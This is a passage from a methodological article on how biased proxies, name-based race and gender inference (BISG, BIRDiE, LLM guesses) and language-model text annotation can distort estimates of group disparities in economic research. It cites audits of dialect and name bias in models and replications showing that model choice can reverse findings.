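TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for setting no measurable goal for reducing the racial gap. The IRS agreed to monitor the gap every year, but in May 2025 it considered its preliminary results too early to report. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) called the changes promising, but the committee lacked the data to tell whether they would work.

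Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. The improper payment rate on refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, according to Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*. That rise may increase the pressure to audit these credits. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the agency will pursue them because auditing them by post is cheap. In September 2026, audits still fell mostly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers, according to Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*. This pattern is by income, so we can't tell from it whether the racial gap has narrowed.

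### The same fault in research data

Economists who use audit results to measure tax evasion can mistake unanswered letters for evasion, because the IRS records an audit as having changed the return even when the taxpayer just didn't reply. *Enhancing equity in tax audits*, an opinion piece in Financial Planning, points out that Black taxpayers are less likely to respond. A study that treats every such case as evasion will therefore overstate evasion among Black taxpayers.

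Besides overstating crime in heavily policed places, arrest records can distort the estimated effect of a policy. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 offences a year, and a jobs programme prevents 100 in each. Police make arrests for 10% of offences in the first neighbourhood and 20% in the second. Arrests fall by 10 in the first and 20 in the second, so the programme seems to work twice as well where there are more police. The percentage fall in arrests is 10% in both places, which matches the fall in offences. But if the police also change their patrols during the study, the percentages will be wrong too.

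Posted vacancies, a common measure of labour demand, leave out jobs that employers fill by word of mouth. If offices and cleaning firms each have 1,000 jobs to fill, but offices advertise 900 of them online and cleaning firms advertise 400, the data will show more than twice as much demand for office workers as for cleaners. If cleaning firms advertise 500 of their 1,000 jobs the next year, the data will show demand for cleaners growing by 25% when it hasn't changed. Where more women than men work as cleaners, both errors will distort comparisons of women's and men's job prospects.

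### Testing a proxy

To test a proxy, researchers find a better measure for at least some of the people and compare the two within each group. The proxy passes if, at every value of it,

average of the better measure in group A = average of the better measure in group B

In the example of the two patients, spending of 7 corresponds to a need of 7 in the first patient's group but 10 in the second's, so spending fails as a measure of need across the groups. A high correlation across the whole sample isn't enough to show that a measure works, since cost and illness were highly correlated in the hospital data too.

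Random noise can also make a proxy fail this test, as it did with credit scores, so it helps to run the comparison in the other direction. Obermeyer and colleagues did this when they compared patients with the same number of illnesses and found that Black patients had lower costs. Noise in the illness count is unlikely to explain this. Black patients were sicker on average, so among patients with the same recorded count they were probably still sicker, and noise alone should have made their costs higher.

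Random audits are a better measure of tax evasion. A survey of victims may be better for crime, and a survey that asks employers about all their openings may be better for labour demand.

Even the better measures are proxies, as researchers who rely on a weaker one sometimes point out. A count of chronic illnesses includes only those that a doctor has diagnosed, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in illness may be larger than the measured one. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise measure of health. They also compared blood tests and blood pressure, which have different weaknesses from a count of diagnoses, and found gaps in the same direction.

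The reply is correct when the proxy relates to the quantity of interest in the same way in each group. If both patients had received 70% of the care they needed, their spending would have been equal, and the hospital could have corrected the cut-off by lowering it from 8 to 5.6. The reply is also correct when the difference between groups doesn't affect the result, as with the percentage fall in arrests, or when the proxy is itself the estimand, as spending is for an insurer setting next year's budget.

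Using a convenient outcome fails when a better measure shows that the convenient outcome's relationship to the one that matters differs between groups. The hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests for the patients whose costs the algorithm was predicting. When no better measure exists, a researcher can still report how much the relationship would have to differ between groups to overturn the finding. For example, if recorded spending is 10 for one group and 7 for another, the second group looks healthier. If the first group gets all the care it needs, the second is healthier only if it gets more than 70% of the care it needs.

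## What happens when race or gender is guessed from names and addresses?

A study can measure the right outcome and still misstate a racial gap if it assigns people to the wrong groups. Data often don't include people's race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, but it also generally stops them from asking about it. The IRS doesn't record race either, so the tax-audit study had to infer it. Databases of academic papers list authors' names but not their sex. Researchers then use names and addresses as proxies for race or sex.

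### How BISG works

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two sets of census figures, one on the race of people with each surname and one on where people of each race live:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last term is the share of all people of that race who live in the place. The researcher calculates the product for each race, then divides each product by the sum of them all so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

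The formula combines Bayes' rule with one assumption. Bayes' rule alone would require the share of people of that race *and surname* who live in the place, which the census doesn't publish. BISG leaves out the surname by assuming that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023) find in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* that this is reasonable for a white person called Smith but less so for broad categories. For example, an Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

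Suppose a surname is split evenly between two groups, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the first group and 3 in 10,000 of the second. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its neighbourhood rate per 10,000 gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first group and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for the second. Adding the address to the surname therefore lowers the probability of the first group from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 25%.

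Now suppose the two groups are Black and white Americans, and the neighbourhood is an expensive one that holds nine times as large a share of white Americans as of Black Americans. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black falls to 10%. If that probability is correct and 100 residents have the surname, ten of them are Black, and a researcher who assigns everyone their most likely race will count all ten as white. In a poor neighbourhood with the ratio reversed, she will count ten white residents as Black. These errors come from rounding correct probabilities, and they remove Black people from the expensive neighbourhood in particular.

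### Black residents of rich neighbourhoods

Argyle and Barber (2023), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, measured how often BISG gets race wrong. They used the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina, two states that ask people their race when they register to vote. They ran BISG with each voter's surname, party and census tract (an area of a few thousand people) and assigned each voter the most probable race. About 15% of the labels were wrong in each state. BISG mislabeled 7% of white voters but about a third of Black voters.

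Among Black voters, the error rate rose with neighbourhood income, from about 50% in tracts with a median income of $50,000–$60,000 to nearly 100% in the richest. Among White voters, it fell as income rose. Income mattered less for Hispanic voters, whose surnames are more distinctive, and the error rate for Asian voters was about 50% at all income levels. Minority women were especially hard to classify, probably because many had taken the surname of a husband from another group.

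The Black voters whom BISG did recognise therefore lived in poorer places than Black voters as a whole. Subtracting Argyle and Barber's North Carolina figures for Black voters from those for white voters gives these gaps:

| White figure minus Black figure | Self-reported race | BISG | BISG plus second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tract income | $13,567 | $21,080 | $16,015 |
| Median home value | $46,922 | $64,033 | $52,131 |
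| Turnout in 2016 | 4.3 points | 30.3 points | 8.6 points |

The turnout figure is so inaccurate partly because of how researchers calculate it. They divide the number of Black voters, estimated here with BISG, by the census estimate of the number of Black citizens. A Black voter whom BISG labels white is missing from the numerator but still counted in the denominator.

The last column shows the remedy that Argyle and Barber propose. They fed the BISG probabilities into a second model, a random forest, along with age, sex, party and neighbourhood characteristics, and set it to give more weight to classifying minorities correctly. They trained it in Florida and applied it in North Carolina, where the share of Black voters missed fell from 34% to 27%. But the share of white voters missed rose from 7% to 8%, and the model overstated the tract income of Asian voters by 7.5%, compared with 3.5%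 for BISG alone. A researcher also needs data with self-reported race to train such a model, and has to assume that names and neighbourhoods relate to race in the same way in her own data as in the training data.

### Cut-offs, probabilities and BIRDiE

Researchers can avoid rounding by using weighting instead of a cut-off. Someone with a 25% probability of being Black then counts for a quarter in the Black average and three-quarters in the white one. Weighting also relies on an assumption, even though it sounds safer.

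Take 2,000 loan applicants in one town, all Black or white, with two surnames. Of the 1,000 people called P, 80% are Black, and of the 1,000 called Q, 20% are. The lender refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones, whatever their surname. It therefore refuses 260 people called P and 140 called Q. The researcher sees only those refusals and the BISG probabilities, which are exactly right:

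| Method | Black refusal rate | White refusal rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Cut-off (all P Black, all Q white) | 26% | 14% | 12 points |
| Weighting | 23.6% | 16.4% | 7.2 points |
| BIRDiE | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

Weighting does worst here, because it spreads every refusal across both races in proportion to the surname. Most of the white people called P got their loans, but the calculation gives them the same refusal rate as their Black namesakes. With two groups, the error has a simple form:

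bias in a group's weighted rate = −(average covariance of outcome and race among people with the same surname and place) / (group's share of the population)

In the example that is −0.032 / 0.5, or −6.4 points for Black applicants. A larger sample doesn't shrink it.

The last row uses Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), the method that McCartan and colleagues introduce. Its core idea is to treat each surname as an equation. If B and W are the unknown refusal rates for Black and white applicants, then

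0.8B + 0.2W = 26%
0.2B + 0.8W = 14%

and the only solution is B = 30% and W = 10%. Real data have thousands of surnames and a lot of noise, so BIRDiE fits a statistical model instead of solving the equations directly.

Weighting assumes that race makes no further difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and place, while BIRDiE assumes that surname makes no further difference among people of the same race and place. Suppose the lender had never met its applicants and refused 26% of everyone called P and 14% of everyone called Q, regardless of race. The researcher's data would look exactly the same, but the true gap would be 7.2 points. Weighting would be right, and BIRDiE's estimate would be nearly three times the true gap. To choose between the methods, she has to know something about how the lender decides.

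Weighting is defensible when a manager reads paper applications, or when an algorithm uses only information that the researcher also has. In most other settings, race affects people's lives in ways that a name and address don't capture. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) agree in *ℓBISG* that BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible. That assumption fails if people discriminate by name. It can also fail when surnames reveal differences within a category, such as country of origin among Asian Americans. McCartan and colleagues suggest adding a finer ethnic classification of surnames to see whether the estimate changes.

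They tested all three methods on a million North Carolina voters. The share registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Weighting gave an estimate of 24.1 points, the cut-off gave 32.5, and two versions of BIRDiE gave 47.9 and 48.5. More precise addresses hardly improved any of these estimates. BISG's probabilities need to be *calibrated*, meaning that 25% of the people given a 25% chance of being Black are Black, but they don't need to be close to 0% or 100% for each person.

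McCartan and colleagues then applied BIRDiE to federal tax records and found that Black and Hispanic taxpayers were much less likely than white and Asian taxpayers to claim the mortgage interest deduction. Differences in home ownership explained only part of the gap.

Where people live can still distort estimates of the racial gap in approval if it affects approval directly and the model doesn't allow for it. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers this case. One solution is to estimate the gap within areas before combining them. Another is to infer race from surname alone, which removes the problem but gives noisier estimates.

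### Language models on voter files

BISG needs tables of surnames by race, which few countries publish. An LLM's training text includes many names alongside descriptions of the people who have them, and the model can also use first and middle names. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested LLMs at guessing the race of voters in Florida and North Carolina. Dasanaike sampled 2,500 voters from each of four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian) in each state, gave the models each voter's full name and county, and asked for a single racial category.

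The best performer in the main test, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, was right for 83.8% of voters in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina. BISG with surname and county was right for 68.2% and 68.9%. This comparison favors the LLM because it had first names and BISG did not. Dasanaike (2026) made the comparison in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, an earlier version of the work. The later paper adds a version of BISG that also uses first and middle names, which cuts the LLM's lead to between five and six points.

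Most of Gemini's remaining lead over BISG came from Black and Asian voters. Gemini correctly identified 82% of Black voters in Florida, compared with 67% for BISG with full names. It did worse than BISG on white voters, correctly identifying 84% in North Carolina compared with 93%.

Accuracy depends heavily on the model. Dasanaike ran 35 models on smaller samples from four states, with reasoning set as low as each would allow. Thirty beat surname-only BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash beat the full-name version in all four. Newer models weren't reliably better, and more reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini was right 73% of the time with reasoning switched off. With high reasoning, it was right only 33% of the time and labelled 91% of voters white in a sample that was one-quarter white.

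Memorising people's race from North Carolina's online voter file seems unlikely to explain much of the models' accuracy. The models also did well in Alabama and South Carolina, which have never posted their voter files, and Gemini was about as accurate on invented voters, whose first names and surnames Dasanaike had shuffled within each race, as on real ones.

LLMs reduce the income problem only for some groups and in some states. In South Carolina, each additional $10,000 of neighbourhood income raised the odds that BISG would label a Black voter white by about 30%, compared with about 15% for Gemini. The improvement was at least as large in North Carolina and Alabama, but Florida showed no improvement (9% with BISG and 11% with Gemini). Hispanic voters saw no overall benefit either, because those with names that sound white tend to live in richer places, so a method that relies on names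 also mislabels richer Hispanic voters as white more often.

For an economist, the error in the estimated gap matters more than the accuracy of the labels. Dasanaike compared gaps between minority and white voters with the true ones and averaged the errors across three minority groups and two states:

| Average error, in percentage points | Frequent voting | Living in a higher-income area | Registered as a Democrat |
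|---|---|---|---|
| BISG | 4.1 | 7.2 | 22.7 |
| BISG with BIRDiE | 3.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| LLM labels | 1.9 | 2.4 | 10.8 |
| Name-only classifier trained on LLM labels, with BIRDiE | 7.4 | 6.2 | 4.2 |

LLM labels were best for the two outcomes that vary a lot from place to place, and BIRDiE was clearly better for party. BIRDiE did poorly on income partly because Dasanaike ran it without following McCartan and colleagues' recommendation to let the outcome vary by area. The LLM labels had a large error on party, giving a Black–white gap of 40.5 points in North Carolina when the true gap was 58.3.

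BISG made the income gap too small in this test but too large in Argyle and Barber's, probably because Dasanaike's version used only the county. A county contains rich and poor neighbourhoods, so errors mixed Black and white voters together instead of being concentrated among Black residents of rich tracts. His samples also had as many Black voters as white ones, so Black voters labelled white lowered the white average further. Researchers therefore can't assume they know the direction of BISG's bias.

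Standard measures of uncertainty do little to reveal these errors. Dasanaike trained a small classifier on the LLM's labels, used its probabilities to draw 500 possible sets of race labels, and built an interval around each estimated gap. The intervals contained the true gap in five of the twelve comparisons for voting and income, and in none of the six for party.

Researchers outside the United States often have no alternative, and accuracy there depends on how much names differ between groups. In Lebanon, Gemini identified the religious sect of 97% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. A researcher with no true labels can estimate accuracy by running several models and checking how often they agree. Across eight datasets, agreement between three models closely tracked their accuracy.

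### Guessing gender from first names

Tools that infer gender mostly use a list showing what share of people with each name are women. If 77% of people called Leslie on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%. The list also has to resemble the people under study, because someone named Andrea is usually a woman in the United States but a man in Italy.

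Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 people who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and compared their answers about themselves with the guesses of tools that infer demographics from names. The most popular tool, genderize.io, misgendered 4.6% of them, an error rate most researchers would accept. But it misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men, and it was wrong about 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men.

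Those rates would badly distort a study of women in economics. In a group of 1,000 Chinese women and 1,000 Chinese men, the tool would count 570 + 130 = 700 women, or 35% of the group instead of half, if each error put the person in the opposite category. One cause of the errors is that spelling a Chinese name in Latin letters discards much of its information. The pattern doesn't hold for all Asian names. Slightly more than half of the Japanese authors whom the tool misgendered were men, so a single correction for "Asian" authors would fail.

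As a precaution, researchers often keep only the names that a tool classifies with high confidence. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial services, found that this reduces mistakes among the remaining names but discards so many others that the overall error rate rises. The discarded names are disproportionately Asian, so the analysis leaves out people it might otherwise have mislabelled.

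The tool has only two gender categories, so it misclassified every non-binary person. It also misclassified 57% of transgender authors, nearly all of them non-binary. More data would not fix errors that come from having only two categories.

The accuracy of race-inference tools also varies by class. Among Black scholars, the tools were more likely to label someone Black if they had a parent with a PhD than if their parents hadn't been to college. Among Indian scholars, the pattern was reversed. An economist who used inferred race to study social mobility among academics would therefore start with samples skewed by parents' education.

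### Whether to guess at all

Some researchers think guessing race or gender this way is harmful enough that they should often refuse to do it. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) argues that linking names to identities is flawed in both validity and ethics, and that it harms individuals and whole groups. Lockhart and colleagues add that assigning people a category without asking them continues a long history of officials and scientists classifying populations to control them. Misgendering also hurts people, though someone who never learns that a dataset has mislabelled them is presumably hurt less directly.

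The argument for inferring race or gender is that disparities are easy to deny when nobody can measure them. Without inference, researchers could not have found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often. Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches*, observe that there are few large studies of racial inequality in academia because data on authors' race are scarce, but they warn that careless inference adds its own biases. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that asking people their gender is more accurate and more ethical, but concludes that large historical studies can't avoid inference.

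The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Lockhart and colleagues recommend restricting inference rather than banning it. They advise refusing to infer without a good theoretical or ethical reason, using inference only for subgroups where it is accurate, and preferring group averages to labels on individuals. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* follows the last recommendation. It uses inferred gender and origin to describe whole research communities, and states that its categories aren't people's own identities. Using averages addresses much of the objection to labelling individuals, and BIRDiE shows that averages can also be more accurate. But the averages still leave out non-binary people.

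In some studies, the researcher wants the inferred identity. If she is testing whether employers reject applicants whose names sound Black, she needs to know how employers read the name, and the applicant's self-reported race would only be a proxy for that.

Asking people their race or gender is sometimes more practical than researchers assume. Lockhart and colleagues surveyed the authors they studied, and nearly 20,000 replied. Answers from even a small part of a dataset would show how often the software is wrong about each group. However, people who reply may differ from those who don't, and consent and privacy need care.

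## What happens when a language model labels the text?

Economists increasingly use large language models to extract information from job adverts, complaints to regulators and loan officers' notes that isn't recorded in spreadsheets. In *LLM annotation*, a model assigns a label or score to each text, and economists use the results as data. The method is cheap and often about as accurate as human coding. But texts contain clues about who wrote them, and a model that responds to those clues will make different errors for different groups.

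### From a prompt to a regression

Suppose an economist wants to know whether bank customers in poor districts complain about hidden fees more often than customers in rich ones. She has 50,000 complaints, each with a postcode. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) sets out the usual steps. She first writes a codebook, with a definition of a hidden fee and rules for doubtful cases. She labels a few hundred complaints by hand so that she can check the model's labels against her own. She then puts the definition into a prompt, the written instructions for the model, and a program sends the model the prompt with each complaint. The model returns 1 for a hidden fee and 0 for anything else. If its labels agree well enough with hers, she regresses them on district income.

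The labels depend heavily on the codebook. In the guide's example, which scores how specific students' study goals are, "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0, while a goal that names the day and the five articles to read scores 2.

Other economists use the same procedure to sort job adverts into remote and on-site, as Farahat did, or to score how favourably a loan file describes the applicant. *Measuring Labor Market Match Quality with Large Language Models* has models rate how well workers suit their jobs. When the input included a person's gender, the models rated women higher for traditionally female roles. Such ratings would mislead a study of why women and men do different jobs, because they would make segregation look like good matching.

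*GPT as a measurement tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026) estimates that rating 100,000 sermons on ten attributes would cost between $43 and $1,083 with OpenAI's models, compared with about $700,000 with human readers paid $15 an hour.

### When errors in the labels are harmless

When the labels are the outcome in a regression, the estimates are unbiased if

average of (label − true value) = 0, at every value of the explanatory variables

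The requirement that errors average zero at every value of the regression's variables is strict. If a model overstates a rate for women by 5 points in 2020 and understates it by 5 points in 2025, its errors for women average zero, but a regression that includes the year will show a fall that never happened.

Equal error rates in two groups don't satisfy the condition if the groups' true rates differ. Say that 40% of complaints from poor districts and 20% from rich ones concern hidden fees. In both places the model misses 20% of these complaints and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It then reports 35% for poor districts and 20% for rich ones, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 15. The general formula is

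measured gap = true gap × (1 − share missed − share wrongly flagged)

If the model also mislabels complaints from poor districts more often, perhaps because they are shorter, the formula no longer holds and the distortion can be greater. If the model misses half of the hidden-fee complaints from poor districts, the measured share there is 23%, and the 20-point gap almost disappears.

The condition covers only labels used as outcomes. In an explanatory variable, as noted earlier, even random errors bias the result.

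*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) uses a simulation to show that overall accuracy is a poor guide to how labeling errors skew results. The simulation has 10,000 patients, half of whom take a new antibiotic, and three annotators who search the patients' notes for side effects. The first makes mistakes at random. The second mostly misses side effects among patients on the new drug, and the third mostly misses them among the others.

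| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses side effects of the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses side effects in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The annotator with the least accurate labels comes closest to the drug's true risk. The other two are almost equally accurate, but one makes the drug look much safer than it is and the other makes it look much more dangerous.

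### Names and dialect

Törnberg audited 19 language models to test whether real models make errors of this kind about people. The models came from nine organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Törnberg ran them between January and March 2026 in two experiments, which produced more than four million judgments.

The first experiment changed only a name. Törnberg wrote 211 short self-introductions and inserted first names that are distinctively Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic or white in the United States. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about each person, such as whether they were intelligent, lazy or hireable. The second was the dialect test described earlier, with 15 introductions and 20 messages in both Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). These are the average differences across all 19 models for four of the questions,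 in percentage points:

| The model answers "yes" to | Black name instead of white name | AAVE instead of Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |

The name effects are small, and only 116 of 2,964 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But they follow familiar stereotypes. Nearly all the models rated people with Asian names as more intelligent but less confident, and people with Hispanic names as more likely to be poor. Ratings of self-discipline were lower for all four minority groups. In a large sample, even a false gap of six points would look highly significant.

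The dialect effects are far larger. The AAVE versions scored 14.5 to 98.8 points lower for professional tone, depending on the model. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labeled the tone professional in 94% of the standard versions and none of the AAVE ones. It also labeled 22% of the AAVE speakers as having been in prison, and none of the others.

The two experiments gave opposite results on hireability. Every model rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, and people with Arab names as more hireable still (+7.6 points). But every model rated AAVE speakers as less hireable. Törnberg's explanation is that developers trained their models to pass the best-known test for hiring discrimination, in which researchers swap the name on a CV, and overcorrected. That is plausible, though the experiments can't confirm it.

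An economist who checked a model by swapping names would therefore conclude that it was fair to Black applicants, or even generous. But the same model would give much lower scores to real cover letters written in AAVE. Suppose Black and white workers write equally professional messages, but 30% of the Black workers' messages are in AAVE. An average model from the audit would produce a false gap in professional tone of about 23 points (30% of 77.4). From the name test alone, the economist would have expected a gap of one point.

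The size of these effects in real data is uncertain. The AAVE texts were made by applying a list of nine grammatical features to standard sentences, and real writers may use fewer of them at once. The introductions also gave the models little information besides a name. One includes the sentence "I enjoy quiet moments at home." Because the models had to answer yes or no from so little, the name probably affected their answers more than it would in a full CV. The audit also has no human coders for comparison. If the goal is to estimate how a typical employer would perceive a letter, some of the markdown may be accurate, but it would then measure the employer's prejudice rather than the applicant's professionalism.

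All of Törnberg's cues are American. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extends the test to Nigeria, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English and ten models that anyone can download. All ten associated both AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative descriptions of tenants, neighbours and flatmates than Standard American English, and the descriptions were most negative for Pidgin. Compared with Standard American English, Nigerian Standard English drew less negative descriptions for tenants but more negative ones for flatmates. Prestige therefore seems to matter as well as race. The study measures how likely a model is to produce a given adjective, which is only indirect evidence of the labels it would assign. The Nigerian sentences were themselves written by a language model.

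Errors can also depend on whom a text is about or on its grammar. *Rating the Raters* (2026) finds that models' threshold for calling a comment hateful shifts with the group the comment targets, so a comparison of hatred against different groups would partly measure differences in the threshold. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) finds that models tend to label exchanges as escalating where people address each other as "you", which distorts studies of how online arguments develop.

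### Equally good models, different findings

Researchers often choose a model by its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, but two models with the same score can get different questions right. Yang and Wang compared models' answers to 12,032 benchmark questions. Even the top models, all with accuracy above 60%, disagreed with each other on 16% to 38% of them.

To see whether this matters for research, Yang and Wang repeated two published studies with labels from eight models. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils in their first two years of school. Based on human graders' scores of the pupils' essays, the programme's estimated effect on writing about social studies was 0.44. The estimates based on the models' scores were also positive but lower, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. A school district weighing the cost of the programme could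 reach opposite decisions depending on which model had marked the essays. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores didn't give the estimate closest to 0.44.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. The original analysis found that it does. Some of the eight language models produced the same result, but two produced the opposite. One of those two, Google's Gemma-3-27B, had come closest to the human estimate in the literacy trial, so a model's good result in one study is a poor guide to how it will do in the next. However, crowd workers labelled the original news items, and they may have made mistakes too.

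Two other studies found similar reversals. In one of the replications in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), changing the model reversed the sign of the effect. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026), the most accurate of several ways of labelling dialogue clips produced a statistically significant effect in the wrong direction. Both studies recovered sound estimates by using a sample of human labels to correct the model's labels, a method a later section explains.

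### Models that avoid awkward answers

Developers train models to be polite and inoffensive, which may affect how the models label text. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) calls this problem social-desirability bias, after the tendency of survey respondents to give the answer that sounds best. Kotte tested three small models on six sets of tweets that people had already labelled.

The models erred in different directions. Zephyr missed 73% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3% of the others, while Mistral labelled 60% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech. On abortion, all three models' labels shifted toward the middle. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as opposing abortion, but Zephyr labelled only 28% that way and the other two 44%. An economist using these labels would underestimate how divided people are. Rewording the prompt didn't reliably help, and telling Mistral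 to take care over safety and fairness lowered the share it labelled as opposing abortion from 44% to 37%.

Zephyr's estimate for hate speech was exactly right, at 43%, but only because its errors happened to cancel out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. The same error rates would distort a comparison between groups. If two equally large groups of users had hate speech in 33% and 53% of their tweets, Zephyr would still report 43% overall, but by the formula above, the 20-point gap between the groups would shrink to 9 points.

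Kotte's models are small and old, and they differ in too many ways to show that training for politeness caused the errors. Much stronger models may not share these particular faults.

### How much the choice of model and prompt matters

*Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), is the largest test of how such errors affect conclusions. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two sets of texts, such as those by male and female authors, once with the original human labels and once with each set of model labels.

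Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed no significant difference in 32% of cases and a difference in the opposite direction in 4%. Baumann and colleagues gave the two kinds of case equal weight and put the risk of a wrong conclusion at 31%. For the smallest models the risk was about 50%, roughly the same as with random labels. The risk was lower when labels were more accurate, but even highly accurate labels could lead to wrong conclusions.

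A dishonest researcher could skew the results much more by trying many combinations of model and prompt and reporting only one that gave a significant difference. For 94% of the hypotheses with no true difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant difference. Limiting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 70%. Readers of the published paper would not see the combinations that the researcher had tried and dropped.

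The 31% probably overstates how often a careful researcher would be badly misled. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, this counts as a wrong conclusion in the study, though the two estimates are nearly identical. Errors were most common close to the 0.05 threshold but remained frequent far from it. Even GPT-4o's estimates of effect size were off by 41% on average when their direction was right.

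Asirvatham and colleagues are much more optimistic. They tested newer GPT models on more than 1,000 human-labelled tasks and found the models generally indistinguishable from human coders and insensitive to the wording of the prompt. Two of the three authors did the work at OpenAI, which sells the models. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt style explained very little of the risk on average. But changing a few labels can move a result across a threshold, and someone who tries enough prompts will find one that changes the result this way.

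### Human coders make mistakes too

Judging LLM annotation fairly requires comparing it with the alternative, which is usually a few research assistants or paid crowd workers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), the three authors, all PhD students, labelled texts from 14 political science studies by hand and gave the same codebooks to 13 models, up to GPT-5.5, and to 165 crowd workers.

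Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the clearer tasks, the three students agreed with one another at an average of 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the harder tasks, the students' agreement fell to 0.28, while the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The crowd workers did worse than the models on both kinds of task. Models also disagreed on the same texts that people disagreed on, which suggests that many apparent errors come from ambiguous texts or vague codebooks. When the students rewrote one codebook more clearly, their agreement with one another rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

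Other comparisons have had similar results. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports that the best models agreed with an expert standard on 87% to 93% of labels for interviews from humanitarian work, about as often as the average human coder did.

Human coders can also share a bias. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) had an expert compare human and model labels without knowing which was which. For some categories, the expert rejected the human coders' shared reading and preferred the model's. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) asked annotators to predict how other people would judge a text. Women made noticeably more errors predicting men's judgments than predicting women's, while a model's errors were about the same for both.

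These results are good evidence that a capable model can replace a human coder for many tasks, but weaker evidence about whether the model is biased against a group. If 5% of the texts are in a dialect and the model gets every one of them wrong, overall agreement falls by only five percentage points. A random check of 100 texts would include about five of them, too few for most researchers to notice a pattern. If human coders also mark down the dialect, the model's biased labels will match theirs and be scored as correct.

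Few studies report separately by group how often a model's labels agree with people's. One that does, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), compared a model's labels with those of individual annotators from different backgrounds. In two of its three datasets, the model's error rate didn't differ between groups. In the third, the model disagreed with Black annotators 38% of the time and with annotators from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. The study compared groups of annotators, so it doesn't show how the model treats text by different groups of writers.

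### Newer models

*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested whether language models label what a text says or what they already know. Wang and Song ran the tests in late October 2026 on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the newest models with published tests of this kind. In short invented texts, they named ordinary people after 995 celebrities, then asked the models for each person's occupation, age, country and gender. They told the models to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" if it didn't say.

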